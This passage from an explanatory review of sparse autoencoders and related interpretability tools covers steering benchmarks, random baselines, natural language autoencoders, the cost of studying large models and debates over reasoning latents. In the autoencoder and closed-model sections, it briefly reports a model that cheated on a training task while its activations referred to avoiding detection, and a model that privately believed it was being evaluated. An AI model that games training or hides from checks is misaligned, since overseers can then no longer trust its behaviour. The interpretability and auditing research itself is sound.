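| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection, so poor labels explain much of the SAEs' low score. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the improved SAE, and choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered even worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at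 producing it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the problem is how researchers choose latents. Some latents mostly respond to words in the input, while others mostly change the output, and few do both. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on the word "primary", but turning it up strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another doesn't fire most strongly on words about hair, yet turning it up makes the model write about a girl's messy hair.

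To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first list the words that a latent's direction should make more likely. They then turn the latent up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the model favours those words. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, whereas Goodfire had found that steering worked best near the middle of a model. The results may differ because Arad and colleagues look for particular words, which late layers affect most directly.

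On AxBench, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it did not come from choosing better latents. When they repeated the original test without selection, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so selection raised the scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from a different sample of instructions or from inconsistent ratings by the language model.

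The average for the selected latents also covers fewer concepts than the averages for the other methods. When a concept's latent has a low output score, the method rules out that latent for steering but doesn't supply a better one. Even the selected latents did far worse than prompting, which scored about 1.07 at both layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for Gemma Scope latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, kept those with a high enough output score, and tuned the steering strength for each. The chosen latents scored nearly as high as LoRA on AxBench but lower than prompting. This result covers only concepts for which the method found a good latent.

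Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That is true, but a user who wants a model to talk about baseball has little reason to steer it if prompting works better. Steering is more interesting when a prompt would interfere with the experiment, such as a test of whether a latent causes a refusal.

### Do SAEs beat random directions?

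Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, so their results apply to the released suites only indirectly. They first trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200, and each feature had its own random direction. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so an SAE could in principle have learned one latent for every feature.

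When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance.

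The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, which explains how reconstruction could look good. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all activity. Rare features add little to the reconstruction score, but they may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

This test may be harder than the real problem in one respect, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 100 active latents in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, though nobody knows how many features are really active in the model. The results also don't show that TopK suites such as Llama Scope are more trustworthy, because TopK no longer had an advantage when Korznikov and colleagues tested on real activations.

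For that part of the study, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions in which some components were random. One version had a frozen decoder, so its latents' directions stayed random throughout training. Another had a frozen encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

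The table shows results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing test uses the single best latent for each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The causal editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
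| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.551 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

The probing result is the most worrying for users of the suites. An SAE with random directions did almost as well as a trained one, probably because almost any concept will match some of its 73,728 latents by chance. A latent that predicts a concept fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated that concept.

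The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal about the model. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any real feature. Without turning, the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.1 with a given feature. The versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing.

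Across all models and layers tested, trained SAEs did significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method. The study also shows that a readable label proves little, since soft-frozen latents scored 0.88 and trained ones 0.90 when a language model used labels to predict where latents fire.

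### Why DeepMind changed its priorities

In the March 2025 post, the DeepMind team announced that it would put less effort into understanding and improving SAEs. The team would not have made this decision on the harmful-intent result alone, but other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than baselines at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few clear successes came from narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat the baselines.

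In the post, the team also listed faults that it doubted anyone could fully fix, and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. It planned to work instead on comparing related models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on reasoning models.

Nine months later, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest suite. The two decisions are compatible, because the team had never called SAEs useless and still thought they were worth keeping "in a practitioner's toolkit", especially for exploring puzzling behaviour. Quick exploration is much easier when someone has already trained the SAE. The team gave this convenience as a reason to keep using SAEs, so it is only an inference that it also motivated the December release.

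Some of the new suite's improvements also came from the team's earlier work. The March post showed that training on a chat model's own responses helped, and it described Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign. It introduced a penalty on latents that fire very often, similar to the one in Gemma Scope 2.

A commenter worried that this penalty might break real concepts into artificial pieces, and a team member called that "pretty plausible". Users of Gemma Scope 2 should therefore be cautious about treating several rare latents as separate concepts when they often fire together.

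### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), a newer tool on Neuronpedia, is an alternative to SAEs for exploring what a model represents. It describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. One language model turns the activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate, so nobody has to write correct descriptions for the models to learn from.

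In May 2026, Neuronpedia offered NLAs that Anthropic had trained for the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, one layer for each. According to Lin and Chanin, users could make 120 requests an hour through the API, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, processing a 2,000-token conversation would take about an hour. Anthropic also released the training code.

The best evidence for NLAs comes from their developers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong et al., 2026) describes a test in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. In similar investigations in AuditBench, Goodfire's SAE had provided little benefit. But showing that NLAs are better would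 require testing both tools with the same agent on the same models.

In its announcement, Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that NLAs helped researchers find the training data that caused this. It also reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA's description of the model's activations referred to avoiding detection.

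The main weakness of NLAs is that they can confabulate, producing fluent but wrong descriptions. A description can help rebuild an activation and still contain false details, much as an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the real features. Lin and Chanin asked readers for reliable tests that developers can't easily game, which suggests the field didn't yet have good ones.

SAEs still have some advantages. Their latents have fixed numbers researchers can cite, and the transcoders in some suites support circuit tracing, which a written description does not. Neuronpedia has since added another tool, the Jacobian Lens by Gurnee and colleagues, alongside its SAEs and NLAs.

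Lin and Chanin gave the Gemma NLA the directions of SAE latents, and it sometimes produced sensible labels. They had tried this only informally and didn't know why it worked. It could make labelling cheaper, but the labels would still need testing on new text.

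## Which model sizes remain out of reach?

The largest model with a complete public set of SAEs has about 35 billion parameters. Among larger models, only Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 appear to have public SAEs, and each has them at just one layer. In the table, "dense" means a model uses all its parameters on every token, unlike an MoE model.

| Total parameters | Model | Public SAEs in late 2026 |
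|---|---|---|
| 270M to 27B, dense | Gemma 3 | Every layer and site, plus transcoders |
| 1.7B to 27B, dense | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (five models) | Every layer, residual stream only |
| 31B, dense | Gemma 4 | Every layer, residual stream only (unofficial) |
| 30B and 35B, MoE | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Every layer, residual stream only |
| 70B, dense | Llama 3.3 | One layer |
| 117B, MoE | gpt-oss-120b | None known |
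| About 280B, MoE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None known |
| 405B, dense | Llama 3.1 | None known |
| 671B, MoE | DeepSeek-R1 | One layer |
| About 1T, MoE | Kimi K2 Thinking | None known, though Goodfire has trained one |
| 1.6T | DeepSeek's largest model | None known |
| 2.8T | Kimi K3 | None known |

"None known" means the model has no SAE among the releases Neuronpedia listed in October 2026 or on Goodfire's download page in September. Individual developers often upload SAEs with little publicity, so one may exist elsewhere. The lack of a known SAE matters most for Kimi K3, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It is about four times the size of R1, the largest model with a public SAE.

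Some of the most recent work is on smaller models that already had SAEs. *SAE Interprets MoE* (November 2026) trained SAEs with just over a million latents on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight times the width of Alibaba's widest for that model. They still left 25% of the variance unexplained at layer 30, compared with 13% at layer 4 and 8% at layer 46. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by another Alibaba team, covered every layer of the 1.7B and 4B chat models but only the first nine layers of the 8B model, and only on the residual stream. The team describes full suites for large models as still "highly resource-intensive".

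### Three different obstacles

A researcher who wants to study a large model may find that nobody has trained an SAE for it, that the model costs too much to run, or that its only SAE covers a single layer.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has no public SAE, even though it is fairly cheap to run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* reports that it has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion on each token, and it fits on one 80 GB GPU, according to the instructions in the *gpt-oss* repository. Running it over a billion tokens takes about 10^19 operations, or seven hours on an H100 at the efficiency assumed for smaller models. MoE models often run less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed the run would cost about $210, so a small group could fill this gap.

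DeepSeek-R1 has public SAEs, but few groups can afford to run it for long. Llama 3.3 70B is much cheaper to run, and its main limitation is that its SAE covers only layer 50.

### Hardware for 70 billion parameters and more

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 GB of GPU memory. Goodfire's SAE adds about 2 GB at the same precision. Two H100s together have 160 GB, which leaves a little under 20 GB for processing text. That is enough for ordinary prompts but tight for large batches or very long conversations.

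DeepSeek released R1 with most of its parameters at 8 bits, so its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, which is slightly too little. The usual choices are two such servers or one with eight H200s, which have 141 GB each.

The prices below come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which put an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, an H200 at $6.88 and a B300 at $10.85.

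| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for parameters | GPUs | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 140 GB | Two H100s (160 GB) | $5.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 70 GB | One H100 (80 GB) | $2.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 671 GB | 16 H100s (1,280 GB) | $47.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 671 GB | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | $55.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 336 GB | Eight H100s (640 GB) | $23.60 |
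| Kimi K3 | About 4.5 | 1,560 GB | Eight B300s (2,304 GB) | $86.80 |

A hundred hours of experiments would therefore cost about $590 on Llama 3.3 70B and $4,700 to $5,500 on R1. Two older A100s also have enough memory for Llama, and at Mills's price they would lower its cost to $270. These prices are unstable. The H200 price had risen by 14.7% in a week, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of computing power at about the same time.

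Reading R1's latents should cost less than steering with them. Steering requires the whole model because it changes the output, but latents from an SAE at layer 37 can be read without running the 23 or so layers above it. The layers up to that point hold a little over 400 GB of parameters, which would fit on one server with eight H100s at $23.60 an hour. The shortened model couldn't write answers, but a researcher could give it text that the full R1 had already written, such as Goodfire's public dataset.

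### What quantisation changes

Quantisation stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 35 GB and fits on a 48 GB card, which rents for as little as $0.33 an hour. Quantised files are usually somewhat larger than the parameter count multiplied by the nominal bit width, because they also contain scaling factors and some parameters at higher precision. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives a download size of 1.56 TB for 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 4.5 bits each.

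Rounding the parameters also changes the activations, so an SAE trained on the original model may fit the quantised one less well. Lieberum and colleagues found that going from 32 bits to 16 made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits is much coarser because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Before relying on the latents, a researcher should measure FVU and delta loss on the quantised model. Running a few hundred passages through both the quantised and 16-bit models would also show whether the same latents fire, and would take only a few hours of rented time.

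This problem doesn't arise if the developer built the model to run at 4 bits and the SAE was trained on that version. Kimi K2 Thinking is one such model. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Willison reports a download of 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2, and attributes the difference to 4-bit quantisation.

### Shared services

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers work with large open-weight models without renting GPUs. Northeastern University developed it in partnership with Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, which turns it into a list of operations to run inside the model. NDIF runs these operations on an already loaded model and returns the results. Many people can share one copy of the model, so nobody has to pay for a server that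 sits idle between experiments.

Access requires a free key. According to its home page, NDIF's models include Llama 3.1 405B, and users can deploy others on demand. Its instructions for new users mention "DeepSeek-R1 models", but this could mean the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Anyone who needs the 671B version should check NDIF's status page first.

A service like this is better suited to using an SAE than to training one. At layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, each token's activation has 8,192 numbers, or about 16 KB at 16 bits. A researcher could download the activations for a million tokens, about 16 GB, and run the SAE on an ordinary GPU. Steering needs even less data, because the researcher only has to send the chosen latent's direction. Training a new SAE on a billion tokens would mean transferring 16 TB, unless the service let researchers train on its own machines.

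Neuronpedia's hosted copy of Llama 3.3 70B is easier to use because it comes with labels and example pages. NDIF gives access to every layer, so it is better for training probes or following a concept through the model. Users of either service still need an SAE. NDIF makes Llama 3.1 405B available to people who cannot host it themselves, but there is no public SAE for reading its activations.

### Harvesting activations from a trillion-parameter model

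In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the company describes harvesting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire ran it over 3 billion tokens and saved the residual stream at one layer, which took up about 33 TB after compression. Each server, or node, had eight GPUs and processed 14,000 tokens a second, and Goodfire used ten of them:

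3 × 10^9 tokens / (10 × 14,000 tokens per second) ≈ 21,400 seconds ≈ 6 hours

10 nodes × 8 GPUs × 6 hours = 480 GPU-hours

Goodfire doesn't name the type of GPU, but at late-November prices, 480 hours would cost about $1,400 on H100s or $3,300 on H200s. Storing the data at Google Cloud's list price would add about $600 a month.

Training the SAE needn't add much to the cost. Kimi K2's activations have 7,168 dimensions, so an SAE with 65,536 latents would take about 12 hours to train on one H100, and one with a million latents would take about 190 hours, or $560. Computing for the whole project could therefore cost less than a month of a researcher's salary.

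Those prices depend on Goodfire's software. The company estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. A full week on 80 GPUs is 13,440 GPU-hours, or about $40,000 on H100s.

Goodfire got its speed from SGLang, an inference server, which runs a model efficiently for many users at once. The methods that make SGLang fast also make activations hard to save. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks, so the activations for one document arrive in pieces mixed with those of others. It also splits each layer's calculation across eight GPUs, each of which holds only part of the result until they combine their parts.

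Goodfire modified SGLang to read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results. The program first copied each batch of activations into unused GPU memory, which takes very little time, and a separate process then moved it to disk while the model continued running. Each batch included the source text and position of its activations, so the software could reassemble the documents. Goodfire also used existing texts instead of generating new ones, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but generates new text one token at a time.

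An independent group might get $3,300 from a grant, but it would have more trouble finding someone who can modify an inference server without introducing errors. A mistake in matching activations to tokens may not cause a crash, but it could produce an SAE whose latents have misleading examples and labels.

This obstacle is shrinking. In August 2026, Lin open-sourced Neuronpedia's interp-engine, which can read and change activations at 34 kinds of location in a model. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, it finished one task about seven times faster. The software also includes a tool that recommends GPUs for a given model. Groups that use it would still have to build the storage and SAE training around it, but they wouldn't need to modify an inference server first.

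Goodfire trained an SAE on the Kimi activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning during generation, but the company does not appear to have published the SAE. Its download page had six entries in September 2026, none for a Kimi model, and the post offers only a demonstration.

### What one layer leaves out

The SAE at layer 50 is enough to detect a concept in Llama 3.3 70B or steer the model with it, but not to trace circuits, because no public SAE covers the earlier layers.

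A full set of SAEs for this model would cost roughly $11,000 to train, assuming one SAE with 65,536 latents on the residual stream of each of the 80 layers and 8 billion training tokens. Running the model once would cost about $2,300, and training the SAEs about $8,500. The total is close to the estimate for all 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B. A transcoder of the same width for every layer, which circuit tracing would need, would add another $8,500. Repeated runs with different settings could multiply these figures several times, but a well-funded laboratory could still afford them.

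Using the finished set would also require more hardware. Eighty transcoders of this size take up about 170 GB at 16-bit precision, more than the language model. Holding the model and all its transcoders in memory at once would require a server with eight H100s, at $23.60 an hour instead of $5.90.

### Tools that reach larger models

The Jacobian lens needs far less data than an SAE and is already available for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the model's final layer, averaged over many pieces of text. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, combining this measurement with the unembedding matrix links directions in the middle of the model to the tokens they make more likely. The lens in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* used only 25 passages of at most 128 tokens, about a millionth of the text that Goodfire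 used for Kimi. Because the lens describes directions in terms of tokens, it is less suited to concepts that no single word expresses.

Neurons are another option, because they come with the model and need no training. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Turning off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the MoE sublayers raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents described individual neurons, and another model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

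In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata challenges the main reason for training SAEs, the belief that most neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be readable. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for this belief and reports similar results in models as large as Kimi K3, but calls the argument a working hypothesis and leaves the details for the largest models to a companion paper. If the result holds, the lack of SAEs for very large models will matter much less.

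Some evidence suggests that neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open-weight models as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

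### Closed models

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on closed models such as Claude and GPT because the companies that sell access to them don't provide the activations.

The developers can study these models themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes how Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Anthropic found cases in which the model's activations reflected an unstated belief that it was being evaluated. It checked the findings with other methods, but outside researchers can't repeat the work on the same model. They can only use the autoencoders Anthropic trained for open-weight models and look for similar behavior there.

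### Do findings from small models carry over?

Most research of this kind uses small models, which the conference abstract *NDIF* attributes to limited computing power. The value of this research for understanding the largest models depends on how much changes as models get larger.

Some findings recur in larger models. For example, the signal for known and unknown names appeared in models from 2B to 27B parameters, though all of these are far smaller than R1 or Kimi K3.

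The size of an effect is less consistent. Steering with the name latents worked less well in the 8B and 9B models than in the 2B one. The Qwen team's method for preventing unwanted switches into Chinese reduced them by nearly three quarters in a 1.7B model but by less than a third in an 8B model. Larger models may be harder to influence through a single direction. Their SAEs may also have been worse, or the steering strengths may have suited them less well. Whatever the cause, an intervention may not work equally well in a model a hundred times larger.

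Concepts may also become more specific as models grow. Cammarata trained an image-recognition model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found that people could understand the neurons at every size. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If language models do the same, researchers could find a general concept in a small model but not learn from it how a large model divides that concept. This evidence comes from neurons in image models, so it is only suggestive for SAE latents.

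DeepSeek-R1 is the main reason for caution about extrapolating from smaller models. Goodfire called it "qualitatively different" from models that don't reason at length, partly because steering failed until R1 had finished its opening phrase. But R1 differed from Goodfire's earlier models in both size and training, so its behaviour can't be attributed to size alone. Some behaviours may also be absent from small models, and studying those models' latents would not explain them.

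Gemma Scope 2 offers the best way to test for such trends, because DeepMind used the same methods and L0 targets for five sizes of Gemma 3, the largest with 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. An effect that stays about the same across all five gives some reason to expect it in a 70B model, where Goodfire's SAE allows a check at one layer. A prediction about Kimi K3 would have to extrapolate by another factor of 100 beyond the largest Gemma 3 model, and it could be tested at sizes in between on only one layer each of Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1.

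## Which behaviours do the released suites miss?

A suite can miss a behaviour for two reasons. The model it covers may not show the behaviour, in which case SAEs are needed for a different model. Or the model may show it, but the SAEs lack latents for it because their training text contained few examples. Further training of the existing SAEs may then be enough.

A linear probe can help show why a suite misses a behaviour. If a probe on the raw activations detects the behaviour but a probe on the SAE latents doesn't, the SAE has lost the information. If both do equally well, the SAE has kept it, and the problem is finding the right latents or labelling them correctly.

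### Base SAEs on chat models

Llama Scope, most of Qwen-Scope and nearly all of the first Gemma Scope cover base models, but lying to a user or cheating on a task is mainly a concern in chat models. To test how well base SAEs transfer, Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses to prompts from Google's fine-tuning data. They then ran SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the chat model on those responses. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was larger.

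Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. An SAE without latents for the new features would then have a worse FVU but almost the same delta loss. This is only a conjecture, but it matters for safety research because a concept can be important and still barely affect the average loss. For example, if a model represents "this request looks like a test" on one token in 10,000, and losing that information raises the loss on those tokens by 2, the average delta loss would rise by only 0.0002.

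Delta loss is even less informative on user turns, where replacing the activations with a base SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the loss. Chat training rewards good responses and doesn't teach a model to predict what users will type, so the model can predict the user's words better from an imperfect copy of its activations than from the real ones.

The comparison may also overstate how well the base SAEs do, because DeepMind had not trained the first chat SAEs on real conversations. The gap might have been wider with a stronger chat SAE.

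Llama Scope's base SAEs also did well on chats when judged by delta loss. He et al. ran 4,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested residual-stream SAEs of both widths at all 32 layers and found no significant deterioration except at the last layer. With the wider SAE at layer 15, the loss rose by 0.090 on the chat model, compared with 0.162 on the base model. They warn that this doesn't mean the SAE suits the chat model better, since predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors. For this test they report L0 and delta loss but not reconstruction error, the measure on which Gemma Scope's base SAEs had looked worse.

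Transfer can also fail completely, as it did with the Decode Research SAEs for Gemma 4 E4B. Chat SAEs are safer where they exist, as in Gemma Scope 2. But McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 chat SAEs on responses to prompts from two datasets published in 2023, and those prompts probably include few cases in which a model calls a tool, reads the result and changes its plan.

### Short training texts and long tasks

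Llama Scope's training data contain activations from only the first 1,024 tokens of each document. To measure the effect, He and colleagues took 166 documents of more than 8,192 tokens and ran the layer 15 SAEs on the first 8,192 tokens of each. Over the last 1,024 of these, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The test documents came from a different collection, so the difference in text may account for part of the increase.

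A 12% increase is modest, and the error had levelled off by the end of the test, but reasoning models write much longer texts. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 12,400 tokens per problem when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B attempted AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 92% of a text of that length comes after the first 1,024 tokens, and about a third after the longest position that He and colleagues tested.

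Average error is also a poor measure of how well an SAE captures concepts that appear only late in a long text. A model may detect that a result contradicts an assumption it made 5,000 tokens earlier, which cannot happen in a document of 1,024 tokens. Tool use poses a similar problem. An SAE will probably have latents for code and error messages, since pretraining text contains plenty of both. But a latent for "my last action failed" is different, and learning it may require examples of a model acting and reading the consequences.

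Less is known about conversations with many turns. Lieberum and colleagues left them to future work, and He and colleagues did not break down their WildChat results by turn. He and colleagues expected a small amount of further training to adapt their SAEs to long text, but had not tried it.

### Are there latents for reasoning?

Galichin and colleagues argue that some latents drive a model's reasoning. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of the same R1 distillation, using a billion tokens split evenly between ordinary chats and reasoning text written by R1.

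To find candidates, they compared R1's solutions with standard written solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 used unusually often and that suggest reasoning, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then gave each latent a score:

score = (share of activity near the words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

A latent's share is its average strength divided by the total for all latents. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally.

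Suppose a latent accounts for 0.10% of activity near the words and 0.02% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.08%. If it responds equally to only two of them, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.023%. If it responds only to "however", the score is −0.02%, so the formula rules out latents that respond to a single word.

Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 latents with the highest scores and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each of the 46 by adding the latent's direction at twice its maximum strength. Only nine raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by at least half a percentage point. The researchers tested these nine further, along with one that shortened the model's reasoning. The table shows three of the ten, with the average length of the reasoning in brackets.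 GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and each answer is the majority vote of four attempts.

| Steering | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400 tokens) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| Latent 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| Latent 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| Latent 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

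The largest gain, on AIME, amounts to only four more problems solved with latent 61104, because the test has just 30 problems. The MATH-500 scores are biased upwards because the team chose the latents on the same test. Latent 61104 improved accuracy while making the reasoning slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

### Where the reasoning latents came from

Another experiment by Galichin and colleagues is more relevant to the released suites. They trained an SAE on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with text from SlimPajama, then continued its training after switching to reasoning text, to the R1 distillation of the model, or to both. After each stage, they checked whether the SAE had a latent pointing in a similar direction to each reasoning latent (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

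| Training of the SAE | Found among the 46 | Found among all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, SlimPajama | 0% | 6% |
| Then the R1 distillation, SlimPajama | 0% | 9% |
| Then the base model, reasoning text | 4% | 17% |
| Both changes, text first | 60% | 78% |
| Both changes, model first | 51% | 73% |

The SAE in the first row used the same model and text source as Llama Scope, so Llama Scope probably lacks most of these latents too. Different random starting points can make two SAEs differ, but they are unlikely to explain the 0%, since further training of the same SAE produced more than half of the latents.

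Llama Scope R1 is already a suitable alternative for this model. The result is mainly a reason for caution when using a base model's SAE on a reasoning model, even if the two share an architecture and the average scores look good.

### The case against reasoning latents

Ma, Liang and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) that latents like these mostly detect the wording of reasoning. They examined 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Their main tests used the SAE trained by Galichin and colleagues and Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the 4B and 12B chat models.

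For each combination, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages of general text, all cut into pieces of 64 tokens, and selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most. They then inserted into the general text a few of the words that activate each latent most strongly. If a latent represents reasoning, adding "wait" to a passage about gardening shouldn't activate it.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active. This range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest result among several ways of inserting words. In the main tests, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed large effects.

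The next test covered 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted words. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of each latent and tried to show that the latent did not detect reasoning. Gemini wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its usual maximum, and it paraphrased reasoning text so that the latent barely activated. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning latent. Gemini rated 236 of these verdicts as high-confidence, and seven of the 12 less certain ones concerned the SAE from Galichin and colleagues.

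Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They model an activation during reasoning as:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread over many directions. With an L1 penalty of λ and directions at right angles, the best sparse code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose λ is 1, the cue has length 3, and g also has length 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, at 0.3 each. The code keeps the cue at 2.5 and removes g entirely, although g made up half of the activation's squared length.

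The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a language model had one direction for backtracking, an SAE could learn it as easily as it learns a cue. Ma and colleagues present their simplified model as motivation for their experiments.

### How far the two studies conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Ma and colleagues used the other team's SAE but ranked its latents by a different method, so their 100 candidates need not include the 46. Galichin and colleagues chose latents by their activity around ten words, so many of them may well respond to wording. Steering with such a latent could make a model write "wait" more often and then check its work, which might raise its scores even if the latent represents only the word.

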